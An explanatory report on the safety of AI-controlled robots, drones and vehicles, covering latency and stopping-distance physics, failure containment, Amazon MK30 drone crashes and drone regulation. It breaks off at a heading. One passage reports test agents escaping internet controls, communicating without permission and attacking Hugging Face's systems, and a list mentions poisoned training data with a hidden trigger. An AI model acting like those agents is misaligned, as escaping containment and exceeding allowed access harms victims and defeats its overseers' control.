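# Robots, Drones and Vehicles Run by AI: Physical Safety, Control Delay and Failure Containment

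## What changes when AI controls a moving machine

Embodied AI, which some writers call "physical AI", senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, warehouse robots and humanoid robots. A chatbot is not embodied AI because its output is text, and a person has to act on that text before anything moves.

Embodied AI grew out of robotics, and the border between the two is unclear. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in such systems, treats robotics as the wider field, which includes preprogrammed and remotely operated machines. It reserves "embodied AI" for systems whose learned intelligence perceives, reasons and acts in a closed loop with its surroundings. By that definition, a welding arm that repeats one stored path is a robot but not embodied AI. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues,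 2025), a policy paper, acknowledges that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from older robots, and that many of today's drones use no AI. A falling drone is equally dangerous with or without AI, so the older engineering matters here as much as the new models.

Giving AI control of a moving machine mainly changes how much harm a mistake can do and how much time there is to correct it. People can catch a chatbot's mistake before they act on it, but a wrong steering command takes effect within a fraction of a second, and the car may be in the next lane before anyone notices.

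### The control loop

Every machine of this kind runs a control loop that repeats many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, a computer works out a command, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. Latency is the time between an event and the machine's physical response to it. Each stage adds latency because the camera needs time to take a picture, the computer to process it, and the motor or brake to build up force.

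Physical dynamics can amplify a failure in perception, planning or control before anything corrects it, which Feng and colleagues describe as the main operational difference from disembodied AI. A car pointed two degrees off its lane drifts further out with every metre until a command corrects its heading.

Engineers build the computing part in two ways. The older design uses separate modules. A perception module turns camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a planning module picks a path around them, and a control module converts the path into motor commands. Engineers can test each module alone and, after an accident, check what each one passed to the next. The weakness is that an error in one module affects the modules after it. If the perception module misses a pedestrian, the planning module cannot pick a path around that person.

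The newer design uses one large learned model to turn sensor input into movement. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces robot motion. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper by the founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new non-profit, describes robotics as moving from the older design to this one. With the newer design, a robot can attempt "unload the truck" without anyone having programmed that job. However, there may be no list of objects to check afterwards, and a large model can take longer to compute.

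### Speed, mass and delay

Two formulas from school physics carry much of the argument about moving machines. The first gives kinetic energy, the energy a machine has because it is moving:

E = ½mv²

Here m is mass in kilograms, v is speed in metres per second, and E is energy in joules. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, while doubling the speed quadruples it. A 50 kg cart carries 625 joules at 5 m/s, about what it would gain by falling 1.3 metres, and 2,500 joules at 10 m/s. How badly a collision injures someone also depends on whether the energy is delivered through, for example, a sharp edge or a padded bumper. The technical specification for robots that work beside people (ISO/TS 15066) therefore lists limits for force and pressure as well as energy.

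The second formula gives stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

In this formula, t is latency in seconds and a is braking, the rate at which the machine loses speed, in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the machine covers at full speed before the brakes act. The second term, the braking distance s, comes from the energy formula. A braking force of m·a applied over that distance removes m·a·s joules, and the machine stops when that equals its kinetic energy, ½mv². The mass cancels, leaving s = v²/(2a).

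A cart moving at 5 m/s, roughly a steady running pace, needs 6.5 metres to stop if it has 0.3 s of latency and brakes at 2.5 m/s². It travels 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 metres before the brakes act and 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres while braking.

If a person is 4 metres ahead, the cart travels 1.5 metres during the latency, brakes over the remaining 2.5, and hits the person at about 3.5 m/s with half its original energy. If an extra half second of computing raises the latency to 0.8 s, the same cart with the same brakes travels the full 4 metres before braking begins and hits the person at 5 m/s, with twice the impact energy of the first case.

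Slowing down sometimes shortens the stopping distance more than reducing latency does. The distance covered during the delay equals the braking distance at a speed of 2at, which is 1.5 m/s for this cart. Above that speed, the braking distance is larger. At 10 m/s the cart needs 23 metres to stop, 3 during the delay and 20 while braking. Cutting latency by a tenth of a second would save one metre, while slowing to 9 m/s would save about four. For a machine that can brake or swerve much harder, the delay accounts for most of the distance it needs.

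The formula assumes steady speed during the delay, constant braking and a stationary obstacle. It also assumes that the machine is safe once it stops, which is true of a warehouse cart but not of many other machines.

### What a machine should do when something breaks

A safe state is a condition that a machine can enter after a failure and in which it is unlikely to cause harm. For example, a lift is in a safe state when it stops between floors with its brakes clamped, which inconveniences the passengers but doesn't hurt them.

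A fail-safe machine reaches its safe state by switching off, like a lawnmower whose blade stops when the user lets go of the handle. A fail-operational machine has to keep working well enough after a fault to reach a safe state. A car with two separate brake circuits is a small-scale example, since it can still stop if one circuit leaks. Fail-operational designs cost more because something has to take over from the failed part, usually a spare sensor, computer or power supply that adds weight and is rarely needed.

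The kind of failure response a machine needs depends on what happens when it loses power. A cart on level ground rolls to a halt, but a drone with rotors falls onto whatever is below. The right response can also change from minute to minute for the same machine, because a stationary cart is safe in a warehouse aisle but dangerous if it blocks a fire exit.

Backup parts only help if they fail separately. A common-mode failure is one cause that makes several supposedly independent parts or machines fail together, as when two alarm clocks share a socket and a power cut stops both. Suppose each of two computers fails once in a thousand trips. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in a million. Add a shared fault that disables both once in ten thousand trips, and the pair fails about a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Software is prone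 to this because two computers running the same program share every bug in it.

Containment means limiting how far a failure's harm spreads, how long it lasts and whom it affects. When there is a short circuit in the kitchen, for example, a household circuit breaker cuts power to the kitchen but not to the other rooms. For moving machines, the usual measures include speed limits, fences and keeping the ground under a flight path empty. Software can also contain failures through runtime monitors, which are simple programs that override a complex controller before the machine breaks a limit.

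### Stopping a program and stopping a machine

When software that doesn't control a moving machine misbehaves, its operator can halt it, disconnect it from the network and restore the system from the previous day's backup. Halting it carries no risk of a machine falling on someone.

An intrusion in July 2026 tested these remedies. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack, all within a few days. OpenAI rebuilt one affected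 service in early July, but agents regained internet access through it almost at once. Recovery still relied on ordinary tools. OpenAI stopped test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The theft of some private data cannot be undone, but engineers could reverse most of the damage.

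Physical actions, unlike changes to backed-up data, are typically irreversible, and they can cause lasting injuries such as a broken spine. For this reason, Feng and colleagues treat recoverability, the capacity to detect a fault and compensate for it while running, as a requirement separate from robustness. A halt command also gives less protection, because an aircraft cannot pause in flight and a robot holding a heavy load may do the most harm when it lets go.

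Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the research group Convergent Robotics, note that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network link to every robot would speed that up, but it would also give intruders a way in and raise serious privacy concerns. The white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute notes that developers of the leading chatbots control how people use their models by keeping them on their own servers, while robot makers have strong reasons to run the model on the robot, since a remote server adds latency and the connection may drop. Running the model on the robot therefore shortens t in the stopping formula but also weakens the developer's control over the model.

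Software, however, can spread harm more widely than a moving machine can. Copying a program takes seconds, and a copy can act on the other side of the world, whereas no factory could have put 700 more robots onto the streets over that July weekend. A runaway robot endangers people near it, and a runaway drone endangers people within its battery range. Perlo and colleagues say that finite batteries, limited onboard processing and restricted motion naturally limit risk and give designers more time in the short run, although they expect research to ease these constraints. The Institute's founders, who have good reason to stress the danger of robots, accept that it would be easier today for a frontier AI system to get a human to do a physical task than to do it through a robot.

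These limits apply much less well to a fleet that shares its software than to a single machine. A faulty update can reach ten thousand vehicles as fast as any other program, and the mass and speed of each vehicle then add to the possible damage. This is the common-mode problem at its largest, and the advantage of slow, countable hardware mostly disappears. Limited battery life also has a drawback, because it eventually ends a drone's flight whether or not there is a good place to land.

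### Where a failure starts and where it ends up

Two surveys from 2026 try to map the ways such systems fail. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers and sorts the risks into layers according to a machine's abilities. The innermost layer is perception, which is the only ability a face-recognition door lock has. A museum guide robot adds cognition, a driverless car adds planning, and robot arms and humanoids add physical action and interaction. The outermost layer is agentic systems, which are robots that have lasting memory and use software tools. Li and colleagues regard these as still to come. Each added ability creates new ways to fail, and a fault in an inner layer can spread outwards, as when a misread object leads to a bad plan and then to a dangerous movement.

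Feng and colleagues sort by location in the machine. In a driverless car, their physical layer contains the cameras, laser scanners, steering and brakes. Above it sits a system layer of operating software and internal messaging, then a decision layer that perceives, plans and controls, and finally a cloud layer with maps, fleet data and remote updates. They trace three chains of failure through these layers:

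- A false laser pulse enters a scanner, the perception software reports an obstacle that does not exist, and the vehicle brakes hard for nothing.
- An intruder joins the machine's internal messaging and sends a false speed command, which drives a motor beyond its safe range. The decision software never enters into it.
- Someone slips a corrupted example into the training data. The resulting model behaves normally until a particular scene triggers the hidden behaviour, perhaps long afterwards and far away.

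Feng and colleagues offer the chains as illustrations and say that a full classification is still an open problem. The two maps differ in how they treat accidents. The table of threats in Li and colleagues consists almost entirely of attacks, from doctored images to poisoned memories, so it is a better guide to what an attacker might do than to what goes wrong in normal operation. Feng and colleagues cover accidents alongside attacks. An unlucky reflection can produce the same phantom obstacle as a hostile laser and make the car brake just as hard. Their approach is more useful for deciding how a machine should fail, because the car has to respond safely whatever caused the signal. Neither map shows how often each failure happens, and a long list of possible attacks is not evidence that any of them is common.

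### Whether existing rules and methods are enough

In *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, the conference version of the same paper, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for the full range of concerns about embodied AI. Their review covers the rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union as of 2025.

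Certification is the strongest part of Perlo and colleagues' case. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. This is workable for a factory arm but much harder to apply to a robot that enters strangers' homes and takes spoken requests. It is also unclear who would do the testing, since the laboratories that now check materials and locking mechanisms have little experience with learned behaviour. Their other complaints carry less weight. For example, they find the EU's rules on record-keeping contradictory because the Machinery Regulation requires a year of safety data and the AI Act at least six months. A manufacturer that keeps its records for a year would seem to satisfy both.

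The Institute's founders make the parallel argument about money. By their count, as of mid-2026, companies had raised over $18.7 billion to build general-purpose robot models and humanoids, while dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero". They add "to our knowledge", and they are asking for donations, so the figure deserves some caution. Counting only "dedicated" funding also leaves out engineers inside robot companies who work on emergency stops and collision sensors.

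The white paper itself gives a reason to expect such spending. Published success rates for these models are about 80 to 90 per cent in controlled tests, and nobody will buy a household robot that fails that often. The founders worry more about robots that pass their tests and then do harm in untested situations. Their funding claim is more convincing for that narrower problem than for robot safety as a whole.

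Engineers have been making dangerous machines acceptably safe for a long time. Feng and colleagues describe functional safety, which grew up around industrial robots, as mature and highly codified. Its practitioners identify how each function could fail, judge how serious the result would be, and require more reliability where failure would be more serious. For robots that share space with workers, engineers added further methods, with contact limits based on what the human body can withstand. Aviation has gone further. Certification rules for airliners require that no single failure bring down the aircraft, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes so that other operators can fix the same fault. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge decades of research on robot safety, and the Institute's white paper calls the literature on narrow, task-based robots rich.

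Alt and colleagues argue that existing safety standards and methods are poorly suited to the new machines. The standards mostly aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force, which is why so many industrial robots work behind fences. Driverless cars have the best-developed safety methods of any embodied AI, but these also focus on avoiding collisions. A household robot has to touch things all day. It also has far more possible tasks than a car, and some of the harm it could do involves no impact, such as handing a knife to a toddler.

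Whether AI-controlled machines need a new safety field depends on whether someone can list in advance what the machine will do, because the older safety methods start from that list. A delivery drone's list is fairly short: take off, follow a route, lower a parcel and return. The older methods are largely enough for machines like that, and when one hurts somebody, it makes sense to look first for a known method that the operator skipped or misapplied. The case for a new field is much stronger for general-purpose robots, whose actions are harder to list in advance.

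Some of the old tools may carry over even there. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, works out the states from which a machine can no longer avoid a collision. The cart above, if it cannot steer, is in such a state when it is moving at 5 m/s towards a wall less than 6.5 metres away. Engineers used to have to specify by hand the quantities that describe the machine's situation, but the Institute's white paper reports early work that extends the method to the internal representations of learned models. Someone still has to define what counts as a collision, or more generally as harm. Alt and colleagues consider that definition an open problem for a robot in a kitchen with a child in it.

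## Amazon's delivery drones: a shutdown in flight and a crane struck twice

Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery service, repeats one narrow job, but its current aircraft, the MK30, has crashed on a test range, into a crane, against an apartment building and onto a garage. The public record of these crashes mostly concerns ordinary engineering problems, such as a wrong height reading and an outdated obstacle survey.

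An MK30 weighs about 78 lb (35 kg), or up to 83 lb (38 kg) with its maximum 5 lb parcel, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. Six propellers lift it straight up, and it then flies on its wings like a small plane. The FAA gives its cruising speed as about 67 mph (30 metres per second), while *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an article in the aviation magazine FLYING, puts it at up to 73 mph. The drone serves addresses within about 7.5 miles of its base and drops each parcel into the yard from about 13 feet up. It flies beyond visual line of sight, so nobody on the ground keeps it in view.

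When something goes wrong, the MK30 is supposed to make what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING, unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or, in rare cases, the failure of several systems can trigger this. The drone switches from wing flight to vertical flight, scans for a clear spot and lands there, and a recovery team collects it. Amazon likens this to an airliner diverting to another airport, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*. But the MK30 has to find its own landing place among houses, whereas an airliner's crew can look up a runway. The manoeuvre is fail-operational, so it depends on a working computer, sensors and propellers.

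### Motors that stopped in the air

Amazon tests its drones at a closed range in Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone dropped its parcel at a mock house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), the software cut power to all six propellers, and the fall destroyed the aircraft. Four minutes later, the same thing happened to another MK30 at 183 feet (56 metres), above a taxiway. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The investigation drew on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aviation accidents.

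The MK30 estimates its height partly with lidar, a sensor that bounces laser light off the ground. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) attributes the crashes to a software update that made the lidar more sensitive. The sensor then gave a false height, so the software registered a touchdown and stopped the motors, as it normally does at the end of a landing.

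On the pad, that last step protects people, because a still propeller can't cut anyone. At 217 feet, it makes the drone fall. The contingent landing didn't help because it starts when the software detects a problem, and this software had registered a normal arrival. The NTSB's probable cause, as republished in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. It mentions no broken motor or flat battery.

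The speed and energy of the fall follow from school physics. For a drone of 36 kg, roughly an MK30 without its parcel, falling from height h = 66 metres with no air resistance:

- time to the ground: t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 66 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 3.7 seconds
- speed at the ground: v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 66) ≈ 36 m/s, or about 80 mph
- energy at the ground: E = mgh = 36 × 9.81 × 66 ≈ 23,000 joules, or 23 kJ

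Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The energy is about 37 times that of the previous section's 50 kg warehouse cart moving at 5 m/s. Air resistance would reduce it by an amount that depends on how the drone tumbles. For example, if the drone's terminal velocity were 30 m/s, it would hit the ground at about 26 m/s after falling 66 metres, with about 12 kJ of energy, a little over half the figure without drag.

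The time available for a rescue is shorter than 3.7 seconds, because the drone also needs height in which to slow down. If its propellers could push upwards with an assumed twice its weight, they would slow the drone as quickly as gravity had sped it up. Full thrust would then have to return by the time the drone had fallen half the height, 33 metres, which takes 2.6 seconds. A person watching a screen would have to notice the fall, overrule the software and restart six motors within that time, and the motors would need part of it to spin up.

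Four minutes is longer, but still little time to diagnose a fault nobody has seen before. Ordering the other aircraft to land would not have been an obvious remedy either, because the first drone lost power while landing.

### Rain and the missing switches

Bloomberg reported that both drones were flying through light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse. But FLYING, citing the NTSB's final report, says there was no rain in the area that day.

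The two accounts may be compatible. RecallCheck's copy of the record lists visual flying conditions, which are defined by visibility and distance from cloud and can include light rain. The NTSB's weather entries can also be approximate. Its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a later crash at the same range uses an observation made a nautical mile away, 20 minutes after the accident. If the December report relied on a similar entry, it could have missed a light shower over the pad, but this is a guess, and the published probable cause mentions only the software.

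Whether it was raining matters to anyone operating a fleet. A shower can reach every drone in a neighbourhood at about the same time, so a sensor that gives false readings in rain may bring down several of them. If the air was dry, something else caused the false readings, and operators would need to know what.

The other dispute is about parts Amazon removed. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had lidar and two squat switches, which are metal prongs under the aircraft that push in when it touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no squat switches, and three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg the switches might have prevented them.

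Amazon may have had sensible reasons for the change. Extra parts add cost and weight, and the MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' yards, while the MK30 stays in the air and drops the parcel. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the Bloomberg report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. She also said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

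If Bloomberg's source described the MK27's rule correctly, the rule would have prevented this failure. Lidar would have indicated the ground, but both switches would still have been extended, so two of the three sensors would have indicated flight and the motors would have kept running. Kudrna's objection is partly reasonable, because nobody has flown the faulty update on an MK30 with switches, and switches can fail too. If mud jammed both, the propellers might keep turning after a real landing. But Amazon's fix follows the same principle as the MK27's rule. Kudrna said the drone now uses multiple sensor inputs, so a wrong lidar reading alone cannot cause an accident. The remaining disagreement is about which extra sensor the MK30 needed.

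She declined to explain how the new system works. Amazon had separately found that dust at its Phoenix-area site could, in what it called extremely rare cases, distort the height readings. The missing detail matters because a second optical sensor might be affected by the same dust or rain, whereas a metal prong would not. Amazon suspended customer flights on 17 January 2025 and said, in a statement carried by Drone News Africa, that the December crashes were not the "primary reason". The FAA approved the changes on 12 March, and according to FLYING, customer service resumed in April.

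Amazon also defends crashes at Pendleton in general by saying that it tests its aircraft past their limits there. That explanation fits a September 2024 collision between two MK30s reasonably well, since it happened while Amazon was simulating a motor failure, though DroneDJ attributes the collision to operator error. The explanation fits the December flights less well, because the first of those aircraft was doing what a delivery drone does every day. The better defence is that Amazon was testing new software on a closed range, so the faulty version destroyed test aircraft and hurt nobody.

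### The crane at Tolleson

On 1 October 2025 two MK30s on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, has a file on each aircraft. Together the files give this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew makes its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstruction |
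| 07:30–08:00 | The crane goes up |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the base |
| 09:49:03 | Its data end at about 200 ft, some 150 ft west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58:04 | It begins to descend from about 200 ft |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 ft, some 160 ft east of the crane |

The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the boom was 197 feet high and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. These figures are not quite consistent, but by any of them the route left no useful margin. It is also unclear whether the second drone began descending before or after it hit the boom. It had been flying east and its last position was east of the crane, which suggests that it was falling because it had already hit the boom. However, the file measures the distance from the crane, and the boom may have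 extended well to one side, so the drone may not have reached it yet.

Amazon's latest scan of the area was nearly three hours old when the first drone struck the crane. Its crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The morning scan was accurate when they made it, but a crane can go up in half an hour, so a scan that is correct at 06:58 may be wrong by 07:30 and stay wrong until noon. This crane had been at the site, not yet raised, for almost an hour and a half before the scan. A scan for objects that are already tall would miss it, although a lowered crane at a work site is a fairly good sign that it will be raised.

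The drone's onboard sensing did not make up for the old survey. The FAA says the MK30's collision avoidance helps it avoid other aircraft and drones. Amazon says the drone can also avoid objects missing from satellite images, such as trampolines and clotheslines, according to Head Topics' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Michigan garage after dropping off shampoo*, a digest of press reports. A drone encounters those objects while descending slowly into a yard. A lattice boom at cruising height is harder to avoid because the drone approaches it at 30 metres per second.

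With half a second of latency and an assumed braking rate of 3 m/s², the formula from the previous section gives a stopping distance of 165 metres. The sensors would have to detect the boom from at least that far away for the drone to stop in time, although a climb or a turn might need less room. The first drone's last data point is about 46 metres from the crane, a second and a half away at the same speed, and the drone was still heading east at its planned height. The file doesn't show any attempt to avoid the crane or whether the sensors had detected it. The morning was clear and windless, with ten miles of visibility, so the weather would not have hidden the boom.

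The first crash should have served as a warning, because the second drone was still at the base when the first one's data stopped. It left 7 minutes and 22 seconds later for the same airspace. Neither file records an alert at the base or an order to hold departures. The crane operator felt the first impact and stopped work, but the files record no call to Amazon. He was still examining the damage when the second drone hit.

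A simple rule would probably have saved the second aircraft: when a drone loses contact in flight, no other drone takes off on that route until someone knows why. Data links also drop for harmless reasons, so each false alarm would delay some parcels. But a few late parcels seem better than sending another 35 kg aircraft into an unexplained hazard.

Amazon resumed flights in Arizona after a two-day pause. Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that an internal review had found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology. Amazon nevertheless added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to watch for cranes and other moving obstructions. If the technology worked as designed, the design did not reliably keep an MK30 away from a crane on its route. That is a more serious limitation than a broken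 sensor, because every aircraft of the type would share it. More frequent inspections shorten the time during which the survey can be wrong, but they don't help the drone avoid an obstruction the survey has missed.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, similarly argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to "a systemic problem". FLYING quoted the remark from the association's comments on a proposed US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. The Pendleton and Tolleson crashes were both common-mode failures, since the Pendleton drones shared a faulty program and the Tolleson drones shared an out-of-date survey. Checking the software more carefully would have prevented only the Pendleton crashes.

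The NTSB has not published a probable cause for the Tolleson crashes, as far as the republished files show. NTSB Reports lists both files as factual reports, which contain evidence but no finding of cause. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, the agency put the case in Class 3, a category of investigation that looks for underlying safety issues. The files list no injuries, but according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026), medics checked one person for smoke inhalation. Each drone's battery broke loose and caught fire, so a crash of this kind can endanger people on the ground even after the aircraft has stopped moving.

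### Testing the emergency landing

Amazon had tested the contingent landing at Pendleton on 21 February 2025, seven months before Tolleson. According to the NTSB report, staff made the test deliberately difficult by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30 while it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground beside the cart. It then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

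The NTSB attributed the accident to the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the crash. The MK30 descended to avoid one hazard and hit another, the cart. A landing system has to weigh both hazards together, and in a real neighbourhood the cart might be a parked car or a child.

The climb afterwards is more worrying. The drone had stopped on the ground, which is close to a safe state, and then it climbed under its own power. The report does not explain why. At Pendleton in December, the software had stopped the motors of drones that were still flying. Whether the two errors are related is unknown, but both involve the switch between flying and being on the ground. A parachute or a mechanical cut-off would not solve this by itself, since each would still need a reliable signal of which state the drone was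 in.

One staged test can't show how often the contingent landing works. FLYING notes that Amazon refines the procedure by simulating failures, fog and blocked landing sites. A crash on a closed range is a reasonable way to find a weakness. Later incidents near homes give a little more evidence.

### Cables, a wall and a garage

On 18 November 2025, in Waco, Texas, an MK30 drone caught an overhead internet cable while climbing out of a customer's yard after delivering a parcel. Amazon said the contact triggered a safe contingent landing. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* describes video in which the drone appears to become entangled, then descends slowly and lands. No one was hurt. The incident damaged some propellers, and Amazon paid to repair the cable.

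This is the best public example of the emergency landing working, but it is unclear what slowed the drone's fall. Reuters reported that one of the six propellers became entangled, after which the motors shut down and the drone made a controlled descent. An MK30 in vertical flight can't stay up without its motors, so either some of them kept running until the drone was nearly down, or the cable took part of the weight. If the cable helped, the slow descent is weaker evidence for Amazon's procedure.

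Amazon reported the Waco incident to the FAA, which opened an investigation. The NTSB declined to investigate and classed it as a "non-action event".

A very similar accident ended worse a year later, on 20 November 2026. An MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. Mint reports that the impact knocked off a propeller and that video showed the drone wobbling out of control before it crashed onto a neighbour's garage. The FAA's preliminary report says it also got tangled in power lines. IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* adds that the electricity company had to switch off the line before crews could remove the drone. The drone damaged some shingles but hurt nobody.

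The customer, Jim Brennan, told a local television station that he had seen the problem coming: "It's going to come up under that wire." In both Waco and Huntington Woods, the drone reached the yard without trouble and hit the cable on the way up. It is unclear from the accounts how it passed the cable on the way down, or whether it drifted sideways in between. One possible precaution would be to have the drone climb back along the path it had just descended, which was clear a minute earlier. Wind and imperfect positioning would limit how closely it could follow that path.

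The two cable strikes also show how much an emergency landing depends on which parts of the aircraft still work. A drone with six propellers can in principle lose one and still fly if the others have enough thrust and the computer adjusts quickly enough. The Waco drone came down slowly in the customer's yard, but the one in Huntington Woods lost control before it reached clear ground.

Between those two accidents, on 4 February 2026, an MK30 flew into the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and fell to the ground. Amazon had started deliveries there in December. According to BGR, the company said the drone was in vertical flight when it struck. A resident who was filming recalled it moving slowly towards the building, Ryan reports in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*. Of all these incidents, this one is the hardest to explain by an unlucky obstacle, because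 a building, unlike a temporary crane or a thin cable, should appear in any stored map, and a slow approach gives sensors more time to react.

In Fox Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*, the resident also said that the propellers were still moving after the crash and that she saw sparks. If the motors were still driving them, the software had left power on after the aircraft was down, the opposite of the error at Pendleton. But the propellers may have been spinning freely. Firefighters found no fire, and the building had minimal damage.

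These accounts do not yet give an official cause for any of the crashes in commercial service. Amazon said it was investigating the Richardson crash. The FAA is running the federal investigation into the Huntington Woods crash that Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*. The NTSB's role is less clear. It first told reporters that it was gathering information and had not decided whether to open a case, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists it as investigating alongside the FAA.

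### How often the drones crash

Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare. After the Huntington Woods crash, it said its drones were making nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of parcels during 2026, according to Mint. Two of the crashes above, in Richardson and Huntington Woods, happened that year. If "hundreds of thousands" means 500,000, that is one crash per 250,000 deliveries, or about one every six weeks at 6,000 flights a day.

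Multiplying 6,000 by the number of days in the year would make the crash rate look too low, because it implies nearly two million flights by late November, far more than the hundreds of thousands of parcels that Amazon reported. The daily figure evidently describes the service after its recent growth. Prime Air had only just passed 100 deliveries in 2023, according to FLYING, so most of its experience is new. The 2025 crashes happened over fewer flights than the multiplication implies, but Amazon has not published the number.

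The rate of one in 250,000 is a lower bound on how often drones have crashed, because it counts only the crashes that became public. CNBC first reported the Waco incident after obtaining video. The Richardson resident was filming because she had never seen a delivery drone, and the Huntington Woods crash was also on video. A drone that came down in an empty field, where a recovery team collected it, might never reach the news. The NTSB's decision on Waco also means that a search of its investigations would miss at least one known strike. An outsider would need Amazon's own count of crashes and contingent landings, and the number of flights, to work out the real rate.

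Two crashes in a year are also too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. They are statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 0.25 to 7 crashes for the same amount of flying. One year's count could therefore make a design look safer or more dangerous than it is.

The uncertainty matters because Amazon aims to deliver 500 million parcels a year by drone by the end of 2030. At one crash per 250,000 deliveries, that would mean 2,000 crashes a year. The rate may well fall as Amazon fixes faults, but it would have to fall a long way for the number of crashes to remain small.

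The lack of serious injuries so far is only partly reassuring. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is approximately 3/n. For 500,000 flights without an injury, the limit is one injury per 167,000 flights, or 3,000 a year at Amazon's target volume. The true rate could be far lower, but establishing that will take many more flights.

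## How the United States and Europe weigh the risk of a drone overhead

Regulators have to decide whether a drone service may fly before it has an accident record to show how safe it is. The United States and the European Union both start from two risks. Ground risk is that a drone comes down and hits someone who has no part in the flight, and air risk is that it collides with an aircraft carrying people. In July 2026 a drone hit a Los Angeles police helicopter during a brush fire and forced it to land with minor damage, according to Police1's *Drone crashes into LAPD helicopter as first responders fight brush fire* (2026). No one reported injuries.

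### Why size, speed and crowding matter

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets numerical targets for deaths on the ground and collisions in the air in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Drone operations should cause fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours. Drones should collide with crewed aircraft less than once per ten million hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and less than once per billion hours where air traffic control separates them. EASA aims for drones to endanger third parties no more than crewed aviation does.

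A rough formula shows what the ground target demands:

deaths per flight hour = L × A × D

Here L is the number of crashes per flight hour, A is the area in which a crash would kill, and D is the number of people per unit of area. Suppose A is 50 square metres. A suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre has 0.005 people per square metre, so a crash kills 0.25 people on average, and the highest acceptable crash rate is one in 250,000 flight hours. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, it is one in 2,500 hours.

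The formula treats everyone as outdoors. If roofs protected nine people in ten, the suburban limit would relax to one crash in 25,000 hours. The previous section roughly estimated that Amazon had one publicly known crash per 250,000 deliveries. If each flight lasts a quarter of an hour, that is one crash per 62,500 hours, which meets the suburban limit only if the formula accounts for roofs.

The European method grades drones mainly by size and speed, while the American proposal relies more on weight. Size and speed matter because a wide, fast drone sweeps more ground before it stops. Weight helps determine whether a hit is fatal, but it matters most for very light drones, because a drone of a few kilograms can already kill if it falls from cruising height.

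### The proposed American rule

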